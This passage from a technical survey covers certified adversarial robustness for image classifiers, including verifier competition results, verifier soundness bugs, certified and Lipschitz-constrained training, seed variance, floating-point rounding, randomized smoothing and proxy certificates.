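α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, but many of the networks were small. The two vision transformers each had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the attack budget for their images was 1/255.

The benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the competition gives a better idea of how long certification takes for image classifiers. He trained six networks to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 ran out of time without proving anything. Run one after another, those attempts would take about 35 days.

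The timeouts also make it hard to say which network is more robust. The table shows two of the six networks, both trained on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last column counts the timed-out pictures as certified, since a longer run might have certified them.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
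| Seven-layer, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

Both certified accuracies are about six times the chance level. The wider network's is nearly six points lower, but its true robust accuracy could still be higher, because certified accuracy depends on the prover as well as the network.

For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 pictures of mixed difficulty across the six networks, including some on which verification had timed out. α,β-CROWN had about six minutes for each picture, and it certified 27 and found counterexamples for 11. A deliberately simple program, which runs PGD and then α-CROWN without splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but certified none. All the proofs on these pictures therefore came from splitting, which is the computationally heavy part of the method.

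### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and a bug can make it report a proof when a counterexample exists. Counterexamples are easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the altered picture. A false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 incorrect answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers deducted 150 points for each incorrect answer and awarded 10 for each correct one. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8, came second overall with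 no recorded errors. However, the error counts leave out any false proof that no rival tool exposed.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) looks for the others by planting counterexamples, much as Zimmermann and colleagues planted errors to test attacks. Its networks are trained to be wrong at chosen points and right almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks will miss the errors and the verifier will have to attempt a proof. Any proof it then claims must be false. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three well-established verifiers. These bugs matter beyond the tools themselves because researchers often use α,β-CROWN to produce their certified accuracies.

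The organisers have since adopted versions of this test. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. Another benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, so the right answer is known for each one.

Developers can also build checks into the verifier. ACT, another competitor, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its computed bounds. If a real value falls outside the bounds, there is a bug. Ladner and colleagues name a more ambitious long-term goal of requiring verifiers to write out each proof in a form that can be checked independently. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

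### Training networks that are easier to certify

Adversarial training can make a network hard to fool without making it easier to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to show that the network's certified accuracy is zero, since a network with 20% certified accuracy would produce the same result about one time in ten. But the result suggests that complete verification is impractical for networks trained this way.

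Certified training computes the worst margins that the interval bounds allow, includes them in the training loss, and adjusts the weights to improve them. This pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, so a verifier has to tighten the bounds less later.

Melis and colleagues report that training with linear relaxation consistently gives worse results than training with plain intervals, even though its bounds are tighter. They cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise.

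Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, because the network has to satisfy bounds that are far too pessimistic. Recent methods therefore mix two losses:

training loss = (1 − w) × loss on attacked pictures + w × loss from interval bounds.

The attack underestimates the worst case, and the intervals overestimate it. The mixture of the two may not be a valid bound in either direction, but it doesn't have to be, because the certificate comes from a verifier that is run after training.

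AD-CERT, the version by Melis and colleagues, starts from an adversarially trained teacher network. For the attacked half of the loss, the new network is given an attacked picture and is trained to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the original. The interval half is unchanged. All budgets in the results table are in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset | Budget | Chance | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
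|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 10% | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10% | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10% | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 0.5% | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that range is less than one point wide for AD-CERT, whereas the teacher's robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 41.99%. However, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is much lower, about 20 points below the teacher's 73.55%.

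Every certified accuracy is well above chance, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 the network is proved correct on only about one image in three. AutoAttack's results show that a longer search for proofs could add less than a percentage point.

The weight w needs careful tuning. On TinyImageNet, lowering it raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the interval loss had too little influence. A comparison with CC-DIST, an earlier method that also uses a teacher, shows the same trade-off between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST and AD-CERT for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the same teacher and settings, CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). CC-DIST's developer reported a certified accuracy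 of 64.60% with a different teacher, so better tuning might close much of that gap.

Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks in all five settings. But Kaulen's seven-layer network for the competition, trained with an older mixture of losses called MTL-IBP, reached 66.04% at 2/255, about a point more than AD-CERT, and its clean accuracy was more than four points higher. Careful tuning of an older loss may therefore help as much as a new loss, although part of the gap could come from differences in how the two groups ran the verifier.

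At a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues was 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a network that does not use ReLUs. The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's collection scored 75.28% under attack with the same budget and norm, so it may well be far more robust than SortNet, but nobody has proved that it is.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

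SortNet belongs to a family of networks whose design limits how much the scores can change when the picture changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. If developers know L, they can certify a picture from its scores alone, without a verifier.

Suppose the attacker moves the picture by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. The whole list of scores then moves by at most Lε. The margin is the difference between two scores, and it falls fastest if one drops and the other rises by the same amount. In that case each moves by Lε/√2, so the margin shrinks by √2 Lε. A picture with margin m therefore keeps its label for every perturbation smaller than

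certified radius = m / (√2 L).

A margin of 1.4 and L = 1 give a radius of about 0.99. In the ℓ∞ norm, each score can change by the full Lε, so the formula becomes m/(2L), with L measured in that norm.

In the earlier small network, the weights that produce a₁ and a₂ stretch every Euclidean distance by a factor of √2. A ReLU never increases a distance, so L = √2. The margin at (1, 1) is 2.5, which gives a radius of 2.5/(√2 × √2) = 1.25. This radius is exact because the tie at (1, −0.25) is 1.25 away.

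For most networks, an upper bound on L is easy to get by multiplying the constants of the layers, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged and the true constant is 1. The certified radius is then a quarter of what the true constant would give, and the error can multiply with every further pair of layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that bounds for the neighbourhood of one picture can be sharper, but they need a more careful analysis of the network there.

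Designers avoid the problem by using layers that preserve distances, such as orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect their input. The product of the layers' constants is then 1, with little or no slack. These layers are hard to train because an orthogonal matrix is no longer orthogonal after an ordinary gradient step. Earlier methods rebuilt the matrix from other parameters at every step, which was slow and kept the networks small.

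In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead update each matrix by a small rotation, so it stays orthogonal. They approximate the rotation with a short formula and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. The network mixes information between neighbouring parts of a picture by shifting some of its features sideways or up and down, which preserves distances exactly. They prove that, within a common class of convolutions that handle one feature at a time, only shifts and sign changes preserve distances. The only nonlinear step between layers takes the absolute value of some of the features. With this design they trained networks of up to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

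The next table gives their results for the ℓ2 norm, so its figures can't be compared with AD-CERT's. The CIFAR networks were also trained on synthetic images.

| Dataset | Chance | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

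These budgets are small. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by only about 0.65 on the scale from 0 to 255. Even the largest budget in the table, about 0.42, is below the 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

On ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%, the largest LipNeXt network had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a budget of 36/255. A second network, trained for a budget of 1, had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy at that budget, but it had only 51 million parameters. At 36/255, an earlier design called BRONet reached 40.7% with the help of synthetic images, half a point less than LipNeXt reached without them.

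Larger networks don't always have higher certified accuracy. When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, quadrupling its parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues blame the drop on overfitting to a small dataset, and adding synthetic images solved the problem.

### Variation between training seeds

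Training starts from random weights set by a seed. Two networks that differ only in their seeds usually end up with nearly the same clean accuracy, but Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that their certified robustness can differ greatly.

They trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. They trained another ten to recognise frost in pictures of the Martian surface, stopping at 84%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test pictures for every network at several ℓ∞ budgets, with a limit of five minutes per picture. The table shows some of the results.

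| Pictures | Budget | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The clean accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified shares could differ by as much as 83 points.

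Le and Cao counted a picture as certified if the network's answer was provably stable, whether or not it was right, so their certified share can be higher than certified accuracy. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have a certified share of 100% at every radius. The difference is small on MNIST, where the networks are almost always right, but on the Mars pictures up to 16% of the answers are wrong. If that rate also holds for the 100 pictures in the test, 77.3% are certified stable but the share both certified and correct could be as low as 61.3%. Guessing between two classes is right 50% of the time.

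Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points. That is less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset, so they argue that many reported improvements are unconvincing. A statistical test on the MNIST results strongly supports this. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was significantly larger than the second-largest improvement, 8.5 points, but not significantly larger than 9.85.

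One weakness of the comparison is that Le and Cao describe ordinary training with no attacks or interval bounds, while the surveyed papers mostly study methods designed to produce certificates. The usual MNIST budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 are more than ten times those in the experiment, and AD-CERT still certifies over 93% at those larger budgets. Le and Cao also chose budgets at which the certified share was falling steeply, so a small difference in robustness could change whether many pictures were certified. Networks built for certification might vary much less. The experiment doesn't show whether they do, but it does show that a result from a single seed shouldn't be accepted without further checks.

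Le and Cao object that training several networks and keeping the one with the most certificates tunes the random seed to the test pictures. They split the 100 pictures into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 at every budget on MNIST, but ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 on the Mars pictures. With ten networks and 50 pictures per half, a low correlation could partly be noise, especially as the Mars networks differed less from one another.

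A deployed network's certificates remain valid regardless of what other seeds would have produced. Variation between seeds matters for claims that one training method beats another, and for predictions about pictures that nobody has verified. Le and Cao recommend reporting confidence intervals and verifying on large, varied sets of unseen pictures. A developer who picks the best seed needs a separate test set to estimate its certified accuracy fairly.

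### Proofs that fail in floating-point arithmetic

All of these proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in double precision when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Subtracting the large numbers first gives the right answer, 1. A margin computed in a bad order could likewise come out as 0 even though a correct proof shows it to be positive.

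The order of operations can depend on the software and the hardware, so the same network may give different scores on different machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore argues that verifiers, which give sound bounds for an idealised network, should instead prove them for the network that actually runs, since that is the one users depend on.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) say they are large enough to invalidate many of existing verifiers' proofs. Le and Cao report that 3% of verifiers' verdicts on Manino and colleagues' benchmark were wrong. Le and Cao also cite Jia and Rinard (2021), who showed how to search efficiently for inputs that break a proved claim through rounding errors. An attacker could therefore look for these failures on purpose.

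Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules by a small amount, which in effect enlarged the perturbation set. One tool could then prove a network safe while another returned a counterexample just outside the real set, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the altered input must obey the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that returned the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation.

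One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds account for rounding error. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding this way protects the verifier's own calculation, but the bounds must also allow for rounding in the deployed network. The 2026 paper *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* addresses the same problem for Lipschitz certificates.

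Manino and colleagues verify the program that runs the network, usually written in C, instead of the formula it implements. The program fixes the order of every operation, which the standard exchange format for networks does not record. The proof therefore also covers rounding, but only for that implementation, so a developer who moves the network to a different library or chip may need a new proof.

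## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and with what confidence?

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't require analysing the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that runs the network on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this new classifier, not to the original network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the label probabilities under noise alone, improving on looser guarantees by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. These probabilities can only be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

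### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the base classifier. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each colour value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to predict for a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "stop sign". A classifier that adds noise once and then applies f, like the one by Pinot and colleagues described earlier, outputs "stop sign" 90% of the time. The smoothed classifier always outputs "stop sign", because its output depends on the probabilities of f's labels under the noise, not on any single draw.

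The theorem says that if the top class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g keeps its answer under every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

This formula allows for all the other votes going to a single rival class. If the runner-up is known to have a probability of at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With q = 0.02 in the example, the radius rises to about 0.83.

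The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 27.7, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes drown out the small adversarial one.

### Why the radius holds

The proof uses the worst base classifier that still labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly. If the attacker moves the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. The 10% of wrong answers do the most damage if they lie where the ratio of the new cloud's density to the old one's is highest. For Gaussian noise, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and doesn't change perpendicular to it. The worst classifier is therefore right on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and wrong on the other. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which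 statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

Only the distance to this boundary now matters. It starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attack brings the centre closer by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The top class therefore keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the vote for "stop sign", and one of length 0.64 leaves at least about 50%. At length 0.8 the lower bound is 37%, so another class could win.

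R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p and σ alone, because the base classifier might be the worst one consistent with those values. Most real networks are not the worst case, and their smoothed versions may be robust well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which g gives the same answer for every input, but the theorem certifies only a tiny radius. For a two-class base classifier with a flat boundary, however, R is exactly the radius within which g's answer stays the same.

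### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it for each picture:

1. Label 100 noisy copies with the base network and choose the most common class.
2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Use the count to compute a lower confidence bound on p, with a 0.1% chance of error.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

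The second step needs fresh samples because the class that won the first vote may have won by chance. Reusing those votes would tend to overstate its probability.

If the classifier assigns the chosen class to 90,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.897. At σ = 0.5 this gives a radius of about 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 it would be if the probability were known to be 0.9. With 900 out of 1,000 copies, the bound falls to about 0.866 and the radius to about 0.55.

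The 0.1% is the chance that unlucky noise draws produce a false certificate. If the certificate is true, no perturbation within the radius changes g's answer. Under probabilistic robustness, 0.1% would instead be the share of perturbations that may succeed.

The error level applies to each picture separately. Among 10,000 test pictures, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10, which could inflate certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Among a million pictures, the expected number is at most 1,000. An attacker can also raise the chance of a false certificate by submitting the same picture repeatedly. If the chance is 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one false certificate.

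### The limit set by sampling

Even if all n samples agree, p may be below 1, because the base network might label some rare noisy copy differently. Unanimous agreement gives a lower bound on p of α^(1/n) at error level α, so the largest radius the procedure can certify is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this limit for α = 0.001.

| Samples, all in agreement | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
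|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

With 100,000 samples, certified accuracy drops to zero at a radius of about 3.8σ, even for a constant classifier. Ten times as many samples would increase this radius by only about 0.5σ.

Increasing the confidence takes far fewer additional samples than increasing the radius. Reducing the error level from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changed little with the error level.

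### Why abstentions count as errors

A picture counts towards certified accuracy at radius r only if the classifier labels it correctly with a certified radius of at least r, so an abstention counts as a failure. If abstentions were left out of the total, a classifier that answered only on its easiest picture could score 100%.

Under this rule, a base classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a certified accuracy of 0%, because each class gets about 10% of the votes and the procedure almost always abstains. Used without smoothing, the same classifier would still be right 10% of the time under any attack.

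An attacker can also make a smoothed classifier abstain. A deployed system may use far fewer samples to predict a label than to certify a radius, and it abstains if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues found that a smoothed ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attack may make close votes much more common. In the stop-sign example, a perturbation of length 0.6 is inside the certified radius but may leave only 53% of the vote for "stop sign". With 100 samples and two competing labels, the winner needs about 67 votes, so the system would almost always abstain and give the driver no answer. The certificate is still true because it describes the exact smoothed classifier.

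One remedy is to certify a radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. Requiring at least 60% of the vote reduces the radius in the example from 0.64 to 0.51. A system that takes 1,000 samples would then nearly always answer within that radius.

### What more noise costs

For a fixed p, R is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides more of the picture, which makes the base network less accurate and lowers p. Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks on noisy pictures because a network trained only on clean ones may not recognise noisy copies. The table shows the best noise level they found for each radius on ImageNet in 2019, using 500 test pictures.

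| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Even the last result is 120 times the chance level of 0.1%. However, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 23 points. A radius of 1 is also small for a photograph of this size, since an attacker who changes 1,000 pixels can shift each by only about 8 steps out of 255.

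Classifiers can tolerate more noise in larger pictures. Averaging each block of 16 neighbouring pixels shrinks a picture from 224 × 224 to 56 × 56 pixels and cuts the noise to a quarter of its original level, while preserving much of the object's shape. A network can use the same redundancy between neighbouring pixels in the full-size picture.

Certifying one image with randomized smoothing took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Brau and colleagues list this running time and the probabilistic guarantee as the two main drawbacks of smoothing compared with Lipschitz networks, which provide a deterministic certificate in a single run.

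### Denoisers and pretrained networks

A developer can put a denoiser in front of a pretrained network instead of training a network on noisy images. The denoiser removes most of the added noise, and the network labels the result. Salman and colleagues proposed this method, called denoised smoothing, in 2020, and later work replaced their denoiser with a diffusion model.

Diffusion-based purifiers lost much of their apparent robustness when testers used better attacks. A certificate from denoised smoothing doesn't have this weakness, because the theorem holds for any base classifier, including the combination of denoiser and network used here. A diffusion model that denoises images poorly would lower the certified radius without making the certificate false.

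Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, collected earlier results for comparison with their own method. The ImageNet figures show how much diffusion models helped:

| Method | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | At radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with an ensemble | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 45.0% | 28.0% |
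| Pretrained diffusion model as denoiser | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| DensePure, another diffusion method | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| Latent-space method (2026, estimated) | 45.7% | 31.1% |

Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% and 19% at these radii. The LipNeXt network trained for a budget of 1, described earlier, certified 22.4%, so smoothing does much better on ImageNet at this radius if a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable. But the diffusion methods are slow. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report about 26 minutes per picture for the pretrained denoiser and 36 for DensePure, compared with 3 for plain smoothing. At 26 minutes each, 500 test pictures would take about nine days on one machine.

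At smaller radii, a pretrained network may help less. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) smoothed two ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.5: a network of the type used in 2019, trained on noisy images, and a large pretrained vision transformer preceded by a diffusion denoiser.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise-trained network: stable | Stable and correct | Denoiser and transformer: stable | Stable and correct |
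|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 79.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 68.4% | 51.6% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 48.2% |

At radius 0.25, the denoiser and transformer certified predictions for 14 percentage points more of the images, but certified accuracy rose by less than 2 points. About 30% of their certified predictions were wrong. Comparing only the number of stable predictions would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

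These figures also look low next to the 54.3% at radius 1.0 for a diffusion denoiser in the previous table. A classifier's certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, so either the two systems differ in how well they label noisy pictures or the test pictures differ in difficulty. Knowing that a system uses a diffusion denoiser is therefore not enough to predict its score.

### The 2026 latent-space method

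Emmanouilidis and colleagues classify pictures without smoothing. A pretrained encoder turns each picture into a list of features, and they train extra layers so that each class's features form a roughly Gaussian cluster. The classifier then picks the cluster that best fits a picture's features, based on the cluster's position, its spread and how common the class is.

A formula gives the distance the features can move before another cluster fits better. Dividing this distance by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant gives a radius for the image itself. The table compares the method's CIFAR-10 results with those of the smoothing methods its paper cites and of a plain smoothed network that Zargarbashi and colleagues tested at σ = 0.5.

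| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 53.0% | 40.7% | not reported |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| Smoothing with an ensemble | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |
| Latent-space method (estimated) | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |

The 78.2% depends on an estimate of the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Emmanouilidis and colleagues use CLEVER, which extrapolates from gradients sampled near the picture. If the true constant is higher than the estimate, the computed radius is too large. Unlike the sampling in randomized smoothing, this estimate comes with no bound on its chance of being wrong. A proven 78.2% would be remarkable, since LipNeXt certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of about 0.42.

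The paper proves that certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2) when the features don't quite follow the fitted clusters, where ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. This result assumes a valid Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't show that the constant is valid. The reported figures are best treated as estimates of robust accuracy that could be too high.

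The claim that the method is state of the art also rests on a comparison with a 2023 benchmark. On ImageNet, both diffusion methods beat it at radius 1.0, though it took only 2.7 minutes per image.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues try to avoid most of the sampling. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the picture once and certifies the prediction if the base network's score for the predicted label is above a threshold. The main version still chooses the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, so it runs the network 51 times per picture.

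The guarantee comes from how the developer sets the threshold, because one noisy copy can't prove anything about a single picture. To set it, the developer runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled pictures that represent those the system will receive. An approval is false only if the picture fails the certificate, so the threshold must be high enough that the proxy rarely approves pictures that fail.

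"Rarely" has to allow for attacks. Suppose the developer will accept false approvals on 5% of pictures. By the same reasoning as in the smoothing theorem, an attacker who moves a picture by r can raise the probability of approval only by a limited amount. It is therefore enough to keep the rate on unattacked pictures below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the target is 1.6%. The rule also adds one false approval to the count as a safety margin, so the proxy may wrongly approve at most seven of 500 calibration pictures. At r = 0.5 the target is 0.41%, so it may wrongly approve only one of the 500, and with fewer than 244 calibration pictures it can't approve anything.

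The next table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. In the last row, the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a picture.

| Procedure | Predictions approved | Network runs per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full smoothing if needed | 72.35% | 829 on average |

The combined procedure approves 2.29 points more than full smoothing. This equals the measured rate of false approvals, so the extra approvals are pictures that smoothing could not certify. Some of them may still be robust, because smoothing is conservative.

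The share of predictions that were both approved and correct was 56.08% for full smoothing and 48.53% for the proxy alone. The gap widened at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, the figures were 47.62% and 28.04%, and the combined procedure was only 1.3 times as fast as full smoothing. For the denoiser and transformer, the proxy scored 34.0% at this radius. Using 20,000 noise draws per calibration image raised this to 42.1%, compared with 51.6% for full smoothing, without adding computation to each later approval.

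### A guarantee for each picture or on average

Full smoothing guarantees, for each picture, that the chance of a false certificate is at most the chosen error level. The proxy gives a marginal guarantee. It limits how often an approved prediction is one that the attack has changed, averaged over the pictures the system receives, the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the random noise.

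A marginal guarantee does not apply to any particular picture or class. Suppose 5% of the pictures a system receives show stop signs. The 5% guarantee would still hold if the proxy approved a changed label for every stop sign and never made this mistake on other pictures.

The measured errors were less extreme but still uneven. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, the rate of false approvals ranged from 2.08% for dogs to 3.46% for trucks. The difference is larger among approved predictions, which are the ones a user would rely on. For ships, 3.8% of approvals were false, compared with 12.4% for deer. The proxy approved far fewer deer, so false approvals made up a larger share. A separate threshold for each class could reduce the imbalance but would require more calibration pictures.

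The developer's calibration set can also be unrepresentative by chance. At a radius of 0.25, the false-approval rate on unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 1.58% over 500 random calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points. Some sets therefore produced thresholds with false-approval rates above the 1.6% target.

The marginal guarantee covers an attacker who knows the network and chooses the worst perturbation of each picture, provided that the original pictures come from the same distribution as the calibration set and the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 system with a version of PGD adapted to smoothing, false approvals stayed below 5% on average.

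An attacker who also chooses the original pictures can break the first condition. They could run their own copy of the system on thousands of photographs and submit only the few on which a small perturbation changes the label and the proxy still usually approves it. Nearly all of these submissions could then be falsely approved, even if the average over ordinary pictures stayed below 5%. The same search would gain much less against full smoothing, because the 0.1% limit applies to every picture.

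A change in the weather or a new camera could break the same condition without any attacker. Recalibrating on recent pictures helps only if they are representative of future ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using proxy certificates for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which pictures need the full certificate. When using them to choose pictures, the developer should run full smoothing on the most important approvals, because running it only on rejected pictures leaves every false approval in place.

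## What do average scores hide about the weakest classes and the worst cases?

A classifier can have respectable average accuracy under attack and still leave some classes almost unprotected. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested it with 20 steps of PGD. Average accuracy was 51%, but it was 74% for the best class and 23% for the worst. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 28%, and the worst class had 0%.

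Some classes are harder than others even without an attack. Accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was 19 points below the average on unaltered pictures and 28 points below it under PGD. AutoAttack lowered worst-class accuracy further, to 12.6%.

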